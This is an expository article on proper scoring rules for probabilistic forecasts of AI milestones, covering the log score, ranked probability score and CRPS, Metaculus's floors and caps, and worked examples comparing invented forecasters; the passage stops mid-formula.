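# Scoring forecasts of AI milestones whose outcomes are dates or ordered quantities

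## Forecasts of dates and ordered quantities, and what a score measures

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Meteorologists issue such forecasts for rain and floods, central banks issue them for inflation, and forecasting platforms and survey organisations now collect them about artificial intelligence (AI). Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method because they can check their forecasts against new outcomes every day.

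A forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single probability. Many questions about AI instead have answers that can be ordered, such as a year, an amount of computing, or a test score. If a system arrives in 2029, someone who expected it in 2028 made a smaller mistake, in the everyday sense, than someone who expected it in 2045. Scoring rules vary in whether they take the size of the mistake into account, and in how much weight they give it.

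### Dates, magnitudes and percentages

The first example is the year in which an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for pre-university students with six problems and 42 points. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, which was silver standard. On 21 July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported an officially graded score of 35 points in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI had announced its own gold-medal result by 19 July, when Willison (2025) quoted the announcement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Both announcements give the same outcome, 2025, for a forecast in whole years, but scoring a forecast in days requires a ruling on which announcement counts.

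When the outcome is a date, the milestone may never happen, and until it does, we know only that the date is later than today. Probability can also be concentrated in certain periods. For example, if a question counts only the live contest, held each summer, a sensible forecast puts almost no probability on the dates between one summer and the next.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, poses a different difficulty because its range is so wide. For frontier language models it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, and gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for yearly growth. Over four years, that interval compounds to a multiplier between 256 and 1,296. An error of 10²⁶ operations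 is a fifth of the Grok 4 run but a hundred times a run of 10²⁴. Powers of ten are therefore a natural unit, because a doubling covers the same distance anywhere on that scale.

A benchmark score (the percentage of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right) lies between 0% and 100%, and the usable range is often narrower. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, and that errors in the benchmark itself can keep the best models below 100%. They model the score as an S-shaped function of a model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. With the steepness of their curve set to 1, a one-unit gain in capability raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the range, but only from 95% to 98% near the top. A forecast error of three percentage points therefore corresponds to a much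 larger error in capability near the top of the range than in the middle.

### The forms a forecast takes

A cumulative distribution describes the whole forecast, whether the outcome is a date or an ordered quantity. For each date or value *t*, it gives the forecast probability, written F(*t*), that the outcome falls at or before *t*. F(*t*) never decreases as *t* increases. It rises from 0 to 1, unless the milestone may never happen, in which case it levels off below 1, at the forecast probability that the milestone ever happens.

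Bins are the simplest way to state such a curve. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panellists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale of the technological impact AI might reach by 2040. Experts gave on average 35% to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for all lower levels. Adding from the bottom gives the cumulative distribution: 0.30 up to level 7, 0.65 up to level 8, 0.89 up to level 9, and 1 up to level 10. When the bins are periods of time, these sums give the curve's value at each boundary but don't determine its shape within a bin.

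A density is the continuous counterpart, a curve whose area between two dates is the probability that the outcome falls between them. F(*t*) is the area to the left of *t*. The curve's height is a probability per year, or per whatever unit is on the axis, so it can exceed 1. Forecasting platforms often collect a density over a limited range and only a single probability for the outcomes beyond each end. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains this for the platform's date and number questions.

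The same curve also gives percentiles. The 25th percentile is the date at which F reaches 0.25, and the 50th is the median. In one snapshot, the forecast for Metaculus' question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* had quartiles of March 2025, July 2026 and October 2028, with 1% of the probability beyond 2099. These numbers fix the curve at four points but don't specify how the 24% of probability between late 2028 and the end of the century is distributed.

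A point forecast gives a single number, such as a mean or a median, and a reader has to know which. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated the failure times of 10,000 products. A forecaster who knew only the overall pattern of failures could have answered 6.00 months (the mean), 5.67 months (the median) or 3.15 months (the 10th percentile) from the same distribution. The choice can change which forecaster scores better. When the researchers scored means by their absolute distance from the outcome, a forecaster whose distributions ran systematically early had a lower average error (0.706 months) than one who used the same information perfectly (0.729 months). Absolute distance is a sound penalty for medians, and when medians were scored this way, the forecaster who used the information perfectly had the lower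 error, 0.686 months against 0.754.

### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule takes a forecast P and an outcome *y* and returns a number S(P, *y*). Some authors treat this number as a reward and others as a penalty. Here, the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, is a reward, so higher is better. The ranked probability score and its continuous form (CRPS) compare cumulative distributions and are penalties, so lower is better.

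Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution Q and considers reporting P. The expected score of that report is the average of S(P, *y*) over the outcomes *y*, weighted by their probabilities under Q. The rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than Q, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950, and McCarthy first stated the modern condition clearly in 1956. The word "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005).

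The condition is easy to break by accident. One obvious scoring rule breaks it by awarding forecasters the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, so a the forecast of 50% would earn 0.5 points. Suppose a forecaster believes that a milestone will fall in 2027 with probability 0.5, in 2028 with probability 0.3, and in 2029 or later with probability 0.2. An honest report has an expected score of 0.5×0.5 + 0.3×0.3 + 0.2×0.2 = 0.38. The table compares this with two exaggerated reports.

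| Report for 2027, 2028, 2029 or later | Expected payment of the probability itself | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the honest belief) | 0.38 | −1.03 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | −1.26 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | minus infinity |

Under the simple payment, forecasters maximize their expected payment by claiming to be certain of the year they think most likely. The expected payment is an average of the forecaster's actual probabilities, weighted by the reported ones, so it is highest when all the weight is on that year. The logarithm removes this incentive because overstating the probability of 2027 lowers the expected payment from the other years by more than it raises the expected payment from 2027.

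Scoring a forecast by its probability density at the outcome also rewards misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a forecaster whose belief is a standard normal distribution. Reporting that belief honestly gives an expected score of about 0.28, but reporting a very narrow block of probability at the centre raises it to nearly 0.40. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, this rule ranked the systematically early forecaster first, ahead of the one whose distributions were correct.

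A proper scoring rule ensures only that forecasters can't expect to score better by misreporting their beliefs. A forecaster can sincerely report a foolish belief and score badly under every proper rule. Under a strictly proper rule, better information also improves the expected score if the forecaster uses it fully.

### Calibration and sharpness

Good forecasts are both calibrated and sharp. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Over many questions, a quarter of the outcomes should fall at or before the forecaster's 25th percentile, half at or before the median, and likewise for other percentiles. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. To check calibration,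 an evaluator computes the forecast's cumulative distribution F at each outcome and plots the values as a histogram, which should be flat. A hump in the middle suggests the forecasts were too wide and a U shape suggests they were too narrow, as Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) illustrate in *Verification*. A slope suggests bias. Poor forecasts can also produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which four forecasters all produced nearly flat histograms, though one issued the same wide long-run distribution every time and two had errors built into each forecast. Evaluators rely on proper scoring rules for ranking because these account for both calibration and sharpness. They can also score a forecast on a single question, whereas a histogram needs many outcomes.

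### Why proper rules can disagree

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution a better expected score than any other forecast. Statisticians call the difference between the two expected scores the rule's divergence. For the log score, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*p*) over the outcomes, where *q* is the true probability and *p* the forecast one, so it depends on the ratio of the two. For the CRPS, it is the squared difference between the true and forecast cumulative distributions, integrated over all possible values. Both divergences are zero only when the forecast matches the true distribution, but the two rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

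In a simulated example, each product's time to failure was the sum of three random periods, averaging three months, two months and one month. Hannah knew the lengths of the first two periods and used the correct probability distribution for the third. Muli knew only the first length and used the correct distributions for the other two. Omar, like Hannah, knew the first two lengths, but he thought the third period averaged three months rather than one.

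| Average over 10,000 cases | Hannah | Muli | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, in months (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.949 | 1.001 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.992 | −1.858 | −1.429 |

Hannah does best on both the CRPS and the log score. Muli beats Omar on the CRPS, and Omar beats Muli by a wide margin on the log score. Omar's extra knowledge leads him to put a lot of density where failures tend to occur, and the log score depends only on the density at the time of failure. But his distributions trail off far too late, which the CRPS penalizes. When Taggart and colleagues split the CRPS by deadline, Omar had the better forecasts of whether a product would fail within any period up to about six and a half months, and Muli had the better ones beyond seven. Of the two, Omar is therefore the better choice for a customer with a three-month warranty, and Muli for one with a twelve-month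 warranty.

More data would not settle the matter. The differences in the table are statistically significant, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many cases. They consider this unavoidable, since the choice of rule decides which imperfect forecast counts as better, so the rule has to fit how the forecasts will be used. This applies to AI milestones, which nobody forecasts perfectly. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) describes the literature on choosing a rule as very sparse compared with the large body of work on what makes a rule proper.

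### Forecasters A and B

An invented example helps compare the rules. At the start of year 1, two forecasters predict when an AI milestone will arrive. They use five bins, the last of which is open-ended and includes the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

| Bin | A's probability | B's probability | A's cumulative probability | B's cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
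| Year 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Year 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Year 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Year 5 or later | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A expects the milestone in the middle years and is fairly sure that it will come neither immediately nor late. B's forecast looks odd but isn't necessarily careless, because a test held mainly in alternate years would justify something like it. A point forecast would hide these differences. Both medians fall in year 3, and both forecasters give the milestone a 0.35 chance of happening by the end of year 2. They differ in the probability they give to the first year and to the period after the fourth.

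One outcome cannot show whether A or B understood the situation better. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, gives the example of a match that the home side will win with probability 0.9 and draw with probability 0.1. A forecast that the home side is certain to win will look better than the true probabilities nine times in ten, but it is the worse forecast because it rules out draws, which will eventually happen. A score on a single question therefore measures only how well one forecast fitted one outcome, and it isn't obvious whether A's or B's forecast fitted better.

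Two forecasters, A and B, predict the year of a milestone, which then falls in year 3. A gave that year a probability of 0.25, and B gave it 0.30. But A gave years 2 to 4 a combined probability of 0.85, while B gave them only 0.40. Which forecast was more accurate depends partly on whether the score gives credit for probability placed on years close to the correct one.

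## The logarithmic score on bins and on continuous forecasts

The log score is ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to the bin that contains the outcome, so probability placed on neighbouring years does not raise the score. The maximum is 0, for a probability of 1 on the correct bin. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the rule in 1952, and meteorologists call it the ignorance score.

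If the milestone occurs in year 3, A scores ln 0.25 = −1.386 and B scores ln 0.30 = −1.204, so B scores higher by 0.182. The score depends only on the probability assigned to year 3, so it makes no difference that A put 0.60 on years 2 and 4 while B put 0.60 on the first and last bins.

### Why honesty is the best report

The proof that the rule is strictly proper uses the fact that ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, with equality only when *x* = 1. Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities *q* and considers reporting *p* instead. The expected gain from switching is the sum of *q* ln(*p*/*q*) over the bins the forecaster thinks possible. Since each logarithm is at most *p*/*q* − 1, the gain is at most the sum of *p* − *q* over those bins. That sum is at most zero because the *q*'s add up to 1 and the *p*'s to no more than 1. So switching never improves the expected score, and it leaves the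 expected score unchanged only if *p* equals *q* in every bin.

A forecaster who assigns zero probability to the bin that occurs scores ln 0, or minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast later. Penalties are already large at small probabilities above zero. In an example from Metaculus, moving from 99% to 99.9% on a yes-or-no question raises the score by 0.009 if the answer is yes and lowers it by 2.3 if it is no.

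### What a difference in log scores means

A single log score is hard to interpret, but the difference between two is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the forecasters gave the outcome. B's lead of 0.182 is ln(0.30/0.25), or ln 1.2. Statisticians call this ratio a likelihood ratio and use it to weigh two hypotheses against the same data. Here the hypotheses are A's and B's forecasts of when the milestone would come. Someone who started with even odds between them should now favour B's by 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%.

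Likelihood ratios multiply as evidence comes in, so their logarithms add. Ten questions with the same result as this one would give B a total lead of 1.82 and odds of about 6 to 1. It would take 17 such questions for the odds to pass 20 to 1. The addition is exact only if each forecast takes account of the outcomes already known, or if the questions are independent. If one research breakthrough triggers two milestones, and the forecasters predicted both before it happened, adding the scores counts much of the same evidence twice.

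Year 3 is also the outcome on which A and B differ least. If the milestone had come in year 2 or year 4, A would have beaten B by ln 6 = 1.792. If A's probabilities were exactly right, A would beat B by an average of 0.83 per question of this kind, so a deficit of 0.18 on one question is weak evidence against A.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that this direct interpretation in terms of probability sets the log score apart from other scoring rules. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who leads by one bit gave the outcomes twice the probability, on geometric average, that the other forecaster did. One bit is 0.693 on the natural scale, so B leads by about a quarter of a bit. Du also describes a betting interpretation. Suppose A and B each divide a stake of 1 among the five bins in proportion to their probabilities, and a bookmaker pays five times the amount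 placed on the correct bin. After year 3, A has 1.25 and B has 1.50, again a ratio of 1.2. If they keep reinvesting everything, the log score determines how fast each fortune grows. A bettor who puts nothing on the bin that occurs loses everything, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity.

Statisticians also use the log score to fit models. Choosing the model with the best total log score on past data is called maximum likelihood, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the most popular way to estimate a probability distribution.

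### From bins to densities

A forecast on a continuous scale gives every exact instant a probability of zero, so the log of that probability is useless. The continuous version of the rule uses the log of the density at the outcome instead. The probability of a very narrow bin is roughly its density times its width, so the log of the density is roughly the bin's log score minus the log of its width. The width is the same for every forecaster and cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the difference between two density scores is still a log likelihood ratio.

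The logarithmic score of a continuous forecast can be positive, because a density can exceed 1. A forecaster who spreads all probability evenly over three months has a density of 4 per year, and scores ln 4 = 1.386 if the milestone is reached in that period. The same density is about 0.011 per day, which gives a score of −4.51. The sign depends on the unit of time and doesn't indicate whether the forecast was good.

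A density score also has no upper limit. Each time a forecaster makes a spike of probability ten times narrower, its height grows tenfold, and the score rises by 2.303 if the outcome still falls inside. Narrowing the spike is risky when the outcome could occur at any moment, but much less so when it can take only certain values. If the answer must be a whole number, a forecaster can place extremely thin spikes on the whole numbers and get an arbitrarily high score without knowing which is correct. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore define the continuous rule only for forecasts that have a density, and the theory assumes that the outcomes follow one too.

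### How a forecasting platform computes the score

Metaculus builds all its scores on the log score, including a Baseline score that compares a forecast with a fixed reference and a Peer score that compares it with other people's forecasts. Computing the log score for a forecast of a date or quantity takes several steps.

Each end of a question's range is either closed (the outcome cannot lie beyond it) or open. The platform converts the range to a scale from 0 to 1, on which a forecast spread evenly over a closed range has a density of 1 and scores 0. According to Metaculus' instructions for programmers, a continuous forecast consists of 201 values of the cumulative distribution, which divide the range into 200 equal bins. The density in a bin is 200 times the bin's probability.

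The platform then sets a minimum density. Its FAQ describes this as adding a uniform distribution of height 0.01 to every forecast. The sample code in the programmers' instructions first scales the forecast down so that the total probability stays at 1. If both ends of the range are closed, the result is 99% of the forecaster's curve plus 1% of a uniform distribution. Each open end also receives at least 0.1% of the probability, which reduces the forecaster's share to 98.9% with one open end and 98.8% with two.

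The FAQ puts the cap on the density at about 35, while the programmers' rules allow at most 0.2 of the probability in one of the 200 bins, which is a density of 40. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* announced a reduction in the limit for automated forecasters from 0.59 per bin to 0.2, the limit that already applied to people using the website. A bot that put the maximum on the correct bin would have scored 1.08 more under the old limit.

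For a discrete quantity, such as the number of Olympiad problems a system solves, the platform uses the probability of the outcome instead of a density, which removes the reward for thin spikes. The floor is 0.01 divided by the number of possible outcomes within the range. With seven outcomes, from zero to six problems, no outcome can have a probability below 0.0014, and the worst score is −6.55. That is 4.605 below the score of an even forecast, the same gap that the density floor produces on a continuous question. The cap also scales with the number of outcomes and has no effect when there are 40 or fewer.

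If the outcome falls beyond an open end, the platform scores the forecast as an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the value be above the upper bound?", and takes the log of the total probability the forecast assigned beyond that end.

### One date question, inside and outside the range

Suppose Metaculus scores the running example as a question whose range covers years 1 to 4. The lower end is closed, because the milestone has not happened at the start of year 1, and the upper end is open. A and B spread each year's probability evenly over that year. A year is a quarter of the range, so the density in each year is four times that year's probability. A third forecaster, C, is certain that the milestone will come in year 1. The table shows the log score at a single moment, before Metaculus averages scores over time.

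| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density in year 3, as entered | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Density in year 3, with the floor | 0.999 | 1.197 | 0.010 |
| **Score if the milestone comes in year 3** | −0.001 | 0.180 | −4.605 |
| Probability after year 4, as entered | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Probability after year 4, with the floor | 0.0999 | 0.2977 | 0.001 |
| **Score if it has not come by the end of year 4** | −2.304 | −1.212 | −6.908 |

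For an outcome in year 3, B's density with the floor is 0.989 × 1.20 + 0.01 = 1.197, and its logarithm is 0.180. B leads A by 0.181, almost the same as the 0.182 on bins. A and B both score about 1.4 higher than on bins, but only because the scale has changed. A year is a quarter of the range, which adds about ln 4 = 1.386 to each score.

If the milestone has not come by the end of year 4, B's probability is 0.989 × 0.30 + 0.001 = 0.2977, and B's score is higher by 1.092. Any forecast scores below zero in this case because the score uses a probability rather than a density. The score does not depend on whether the forecaster expected the milestone in year 5 or in year 50.

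The rule remains proper despite the switch between the two kinds of score, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. The earlier proof still works if the sum over bins is replaced by an integral over the range plus one term for each open end. The range has to be fixed in advance and be the same for everyone.

### The confident forecaster who is wrong

Under the plain log score, C would have scored minus infinity for either of the two outcomes. With the floor, C scores −4.605 for year 3, and B's lead of 4.785 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 120 to 1. That is strong evidence against C's forecast, but C can recover. C would have scored 1.378 if the milestone had come in year 1, so C needs four such successes to outweigh one failure. For an outcome beyond the open end, C scores −6.908 and needs six successes to outweigh it.

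The floor treats every forecaster as if they had given 1% weight to complete ignorance about the date, which blurs the distinction between unlikely and impossible. On the same question, a forecaster who gave year 3 a probability of 0.1% would score −4.27, only 0.33 better than C, and one who gave it 1% would score −3.00. The floor narrows the gap between these two forecasts to 1.27, from 2.30 under the plain log score. A careful forecaster therefore gets less credit for keeping a small probability on an unlikely date.

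### Whether floors and caps disturb propriety

Whether the rule is strictly proper depends on which curve counts as the forecaster's report. Metaculus requires forecasts submitted by programs to give each of the 200 bins a probability of at least 0.00005, which is the same floor expressed as a probability. If the submitted curve already meets this limit and the platform scores it as it stands, a forecaster whose beliefs meet the limit does best by submitting them, and the rule is strictly proper for the permitted forecasts.

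If the platform instead mixes in the flat curve after a forecaster submits an entry, the best entry is slightly sharper than the forecaster's belief, because the mixing then flattens it back to that belief. But the final density is always at least 98.8% of the density an honest forecaster enters, so honesty lowers the score by at most −ln 0.988 = 0.012 on a question, whatever the outcome.

Applying the floor to the score would do more harm. Suppose a platform computed the ordinary log score on bins and raised anything below −4.605 to −4.605. A forecaster who believes one bin has a probability of 0.90 and ten others have 0.01 each would expect a score of −0.555 from an honest report. Claiming certainty about the main bin would raise the expected score to −0.461, because an outcome in any of the ten small bins scores −4.605 either way. Metaculus avoids this problem by applying the floor to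 the forecast instead.

The cap matters more to forecasters with precise information. On a four-year range, each of the 200 bins lasts about 7.3 days. A forecaster might be 60% sure that a laboratory will announce a result in a particular week, and spread the other 40% evenly over the remaining bins. If both ends of the range are closed, the best permitted report puts 0.2 on that week and 0.8 on the rest, which lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.38 compared with having no cap. The sample code makes nearly the same adjustment, by trimming the tall bin and enlarging the others by a common factor. Someone who is 90% sure of the same week, and also spreads the remainder evenly, should submit the same forecast and would get the same score, so the scores don't show which forecaster is better informed. Neither can improve their expected score by submitting a different permitted forecast.

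## The ranked probability score and the continuous ranked probability score

If the milestone falls in year 3, B beats A on the log score, which depends only on the probability given to that year. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed a score in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology* for ordered weather categories, such as four ranges of temperature. His score also depends on how far the rest of the probability lies from the outcome. Meteorologists now call it the ranked probability score (RPS).

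### One yes-or-no question for each boundary

Epstein's formula was complicated, and Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, found a simpler form in 1971. Each boundary between two bins defines a yes-or-no question, whether the milestone will arrive by that date, and the forecast's cumulative probability at the boundary is the probability of "yes". The RPS is the sum of the squared errors of these probabilities, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Here is the calculation for an outcome in year 3.

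| Will the milestone arrive by the end of... | A's probability | B's probability | Answer | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1? | 0.05 | 0.30 | No (0) | 0.0025 | 0.0900 |
| Year 2? | 0.35 | 0.35 | No (0) | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Year 3? | 0.60 | 0.65 | Yes (1) | 0.1600 | 0.1225 |
| Year 4? | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes (1) | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| **RPS** | | | | **0.295** | **0.425** |

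A now scores better. B does slightly better on the third question, but A does much better on the first and the last, where B gave 0.30 to the wrong answer. Year 3 is the only outcome for which the two rules rank A and B differently.

| Milestone arrives in | A's RPS | B's RPS | Better on RPS | Better on log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.495 | 1.125 | B | B |
| Year 2 | 0.595 | 0.725 | A | A |
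| Year 3 | 0.295 | 0.425 | A | B |
| Year 4 | 0.495 | 0.725 | A | A |
| Year 5 or later | 1.295 | 1.125 | B | B |

The RPS is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the milestone will arrive by some boundary with probability *q* and reports *p*. The expected squared error at that boundary is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The same holds at every boundary, so forecasters minimize their expected RPS only by reporting the cumulative distribution they believe. If A's probabilities were exactly right, A would average 0.605 on questions of this kind and B would average 0.710.

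Because the errors are squared, misplaced probability near the outcome adds less to the score when it lies on both sides of the outcome than when it all lies on one side. Suppose the outcome is year 3 and three forecasters each put 0.40 on that year. The first puts the other 0.60 on year 2, which produces one error of 0.60 and a score of 0.36. The second puts 0.30 on each of years 2 and 4, which produces two errors of 0.30 and a score of 0.18. The third puts 0.30 on each of year 1 and the last bin, which produces four errors of 0.30. The third forecaster therefore also scores 0.36, although the misplaced probability lies twice as far from the outcome as the first forecaster's.

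### Epstein's formula and later conventions

Epstein's own version runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2000), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, reproduce it. With *K* bins, an outcome in bin *j*, probability *pᵢ* in bin *i* and cumulative probability *Fᵢ* up to the end of that bin, the score is

3/2 − Σ[*Fᵢ*² + (1 − *Fᵢ*)²] / 2(*K* − 1) − Σ|*i* − *j*|*pᵢ* / (*K* − 1),

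where the first sum runs over the *K* − 1 boundaries and the second over the *K* bins. Since *F*² + (1 − *F*)² equals 1 − 2*F*(1 − *F*), the formula reduces to

1 − [Σ|*i* − *j*|*pᵢ* − Σ*Fᵢ*(1 − *Fᵢ*)] / (*K* − 1).

The expression in square brackets is the RPS. Its first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, counted in bins, and the second term, which is subtracted, measures how spread out the forecast is. For A these terms are 0.90 and 0.605, so its RPS is 0.295. For B they are 1.30 and 0.875, so its RPS is 0.425. Williamson and colleagues observe that counting distance this way treats the categories as equally spaced. A step from year 4 to "year 5 or later" counts the same as a step from year 1 to year 2.

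Some authors divide the sum of squared errors by the number of boundaries, so that questions with many bins don't produce larger scores just for having more terms. Under this convention, A scores 0.074 and B scores 0.106. Dividing by four doesn't change the ranking of A and B on this question, but published scores are comparable only if they use the same convention.

### Good Judgment Open's ordered rule

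Forecasting tournaments had the same difficulty with questions about date ranges and quantities. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, normally uses the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The site's version sums the squared errors over all answer options, including both "yes" and "no" on a two-option question, and ranges from 0 (best) to 2. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

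That score ignores the order of the options. In the running example, B scores better, with 0.675 against 0.755. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that because this score gives no credit for near misses, the site uses a separate "ordered categorical scoring rule" when the options have a natural sequence.

The ordered rule splits the options into two groups at each boundary. Five bins give four splits, starting with year 1 against everything later, then years 1 and 2 against everything later. Each split is a two-option question with its own Brier score, and the rule averages these scores. For an outcome in year 3, A's four scores are 0.005, 0.245, 0.320 and 0.020, which average 0.1475. B's are 0.180, 0.245, 0.245 and 0.180, which average 0.2125, so A is ahead again.

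These are the squared errors from the RPS table, doubled because the site counts both sides of each split. The ordered score is therefore twice the RPS divided by the number of boundaries. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) uses the same average without the doubling, which would give A a score of 0.074. The paper applies this average to forecasts from a geopolitical tournament run by the US intelligence community's research agency. Of the 76 questions in its data, 21% had ordered options, and the terms were weighted so that an ordered question counted as much as an unordered one.

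The two kinds of question still produce scores of different sizes. A forecast that gives each of five options a probability of 0.20 scores 0.80 under the ordinary rule, whichever option is correct, but 0.20 under the ordered rule if the middle option is correct. A forecaster's plain average therefore depends partly on how many ordered questions they answered.

### From bins to a continuous curve

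The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same method to every possible date instead of a few boundaries. At each date *t* it takes the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative probability and the correct answer, which is 0 before the outcome *y* and 1 from then on. It then integrates over all dates:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1{*t* ≥ *y*})² d*t*.

The term 1{*t* ≥ *y*} is the correct answer at date *t*. On a graph, the forecast is a rising curve and the outcome is a single step from 0 to 1. The CRPS measures the gap between them. Because the CRPS is a sum over deadlines, an evaluator can split it by deadline, as Taggart and colleagues did with Muli's and Omar's forecasts.

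Waghmare and Ziegel attribute the continuous ranked probability score to James Matheson and Robert Winkler. Earlier scoring rules had mostly dealt with discrete forecasts, and Matheson and Winkler wanted rules for eliciting continuous distributions from people whose judgments would feed into decision models. They described their work in a research report, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), and published *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* in 1976.

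To compute the CRPS for A and B, suppose that the milestone arrives exactly halfway through year 3 and that both forecasters spread each year's probability evenly over the year. The calculation also needs an assumption about how they spread the probability in the last bin, which the forecasts don't specify. If all of that probability falls in year 5, A scores 0.315 and B scores 0.454. If they spread it evenly over ten years, A scores 0.345 and B scores 0.724. B's score rises more because B put three times as much probability in the last bin as A did, and the penalty depends on the square of that probability.

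An evaluator can avoid the assumption by integrating only up to the end of year 4, which gives A a score of 0.312 and B a score of 0.424. This is a simple case of Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's threshold-weighted CRPS, in which the evaluator chooses in advance how much each threshold counts. The rule stays proper, but it can't distinguish two forecasts that differ only after year 4. Giving extra weight to questions with particular outcomes, however, makes a proper rule improper. For example, if only questions with late arrivals count, forecasters do best by exaggerating the chance of a late arrival.

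### Distance from the outcome, minus half the spread

The CRPS has a second form that is often easier to use. Draw two dates, *X* and *X′*, independently from the forecast distribution. If the distribution has a finite mean, then

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X′*|,

where E stands for the average over draws. This follows from the algebra that simplified Epstein's formula. Before the outcome, the squared error *F*² equals *F* − *F*(1 − *F*). After it, (1 − *F*)² equals (1 − *F*) − *F*(1 − *F*). Integrating the first parts gives the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and integrating *F*(1 − *F*) gives half the average distance between two draws.

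If A's last bin is confined to year 5, a date drawn from A's forecast is on average 0.9625 years from the outcome. Subtracting half the average distance between two such dates, 0.6475 years, leaves 0.315 years. The same calculation for B gives 1.375 − 0.921 = 0.454 years.

The rule would be improper if it did not subtract the spread, because forecasters scored only on average distance would do best by claiming certainty about their median date. Gneiting and Raftery point out a similar defect in the average squared distance, which encourages forecasters to claim certainty about their mean. Subtracting half the spread is exactly enough to remove the incentive, and it does not reward vagueness, because a forecaster who widens the distribution beyond their real uncertainty raises the expected distance by more than they raise the amount subtracted.

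A forecast of a single date has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. This lets evaluators compare people who give one date with people who give a full distribution. A's score is 0.315 years, or about 115 days, so a point forecast would have to fall within 115 days of the outcome to beat it. C, who spread all the probability evenly over year 1, scores 1.83 years. This is about six times A's score, whereas C's plain log score was minus infinity.

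The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome: years for a date, percentage points for a benchmark, arithmetic operations for training compute. If a training run uses 5×10²⁶ operations, a point forecast of 4×10²⁶ scores 10²⁶ operations. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same error scores 0.097. An average over questions in different units has no clear meaning, and the choice of scale can change how forecasters rank even on a single kind of question. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduced a version of the CRPS that does not depend on the scale.

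For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the score has an exact formula. With *z* = (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*, it is

*σ*[*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π],

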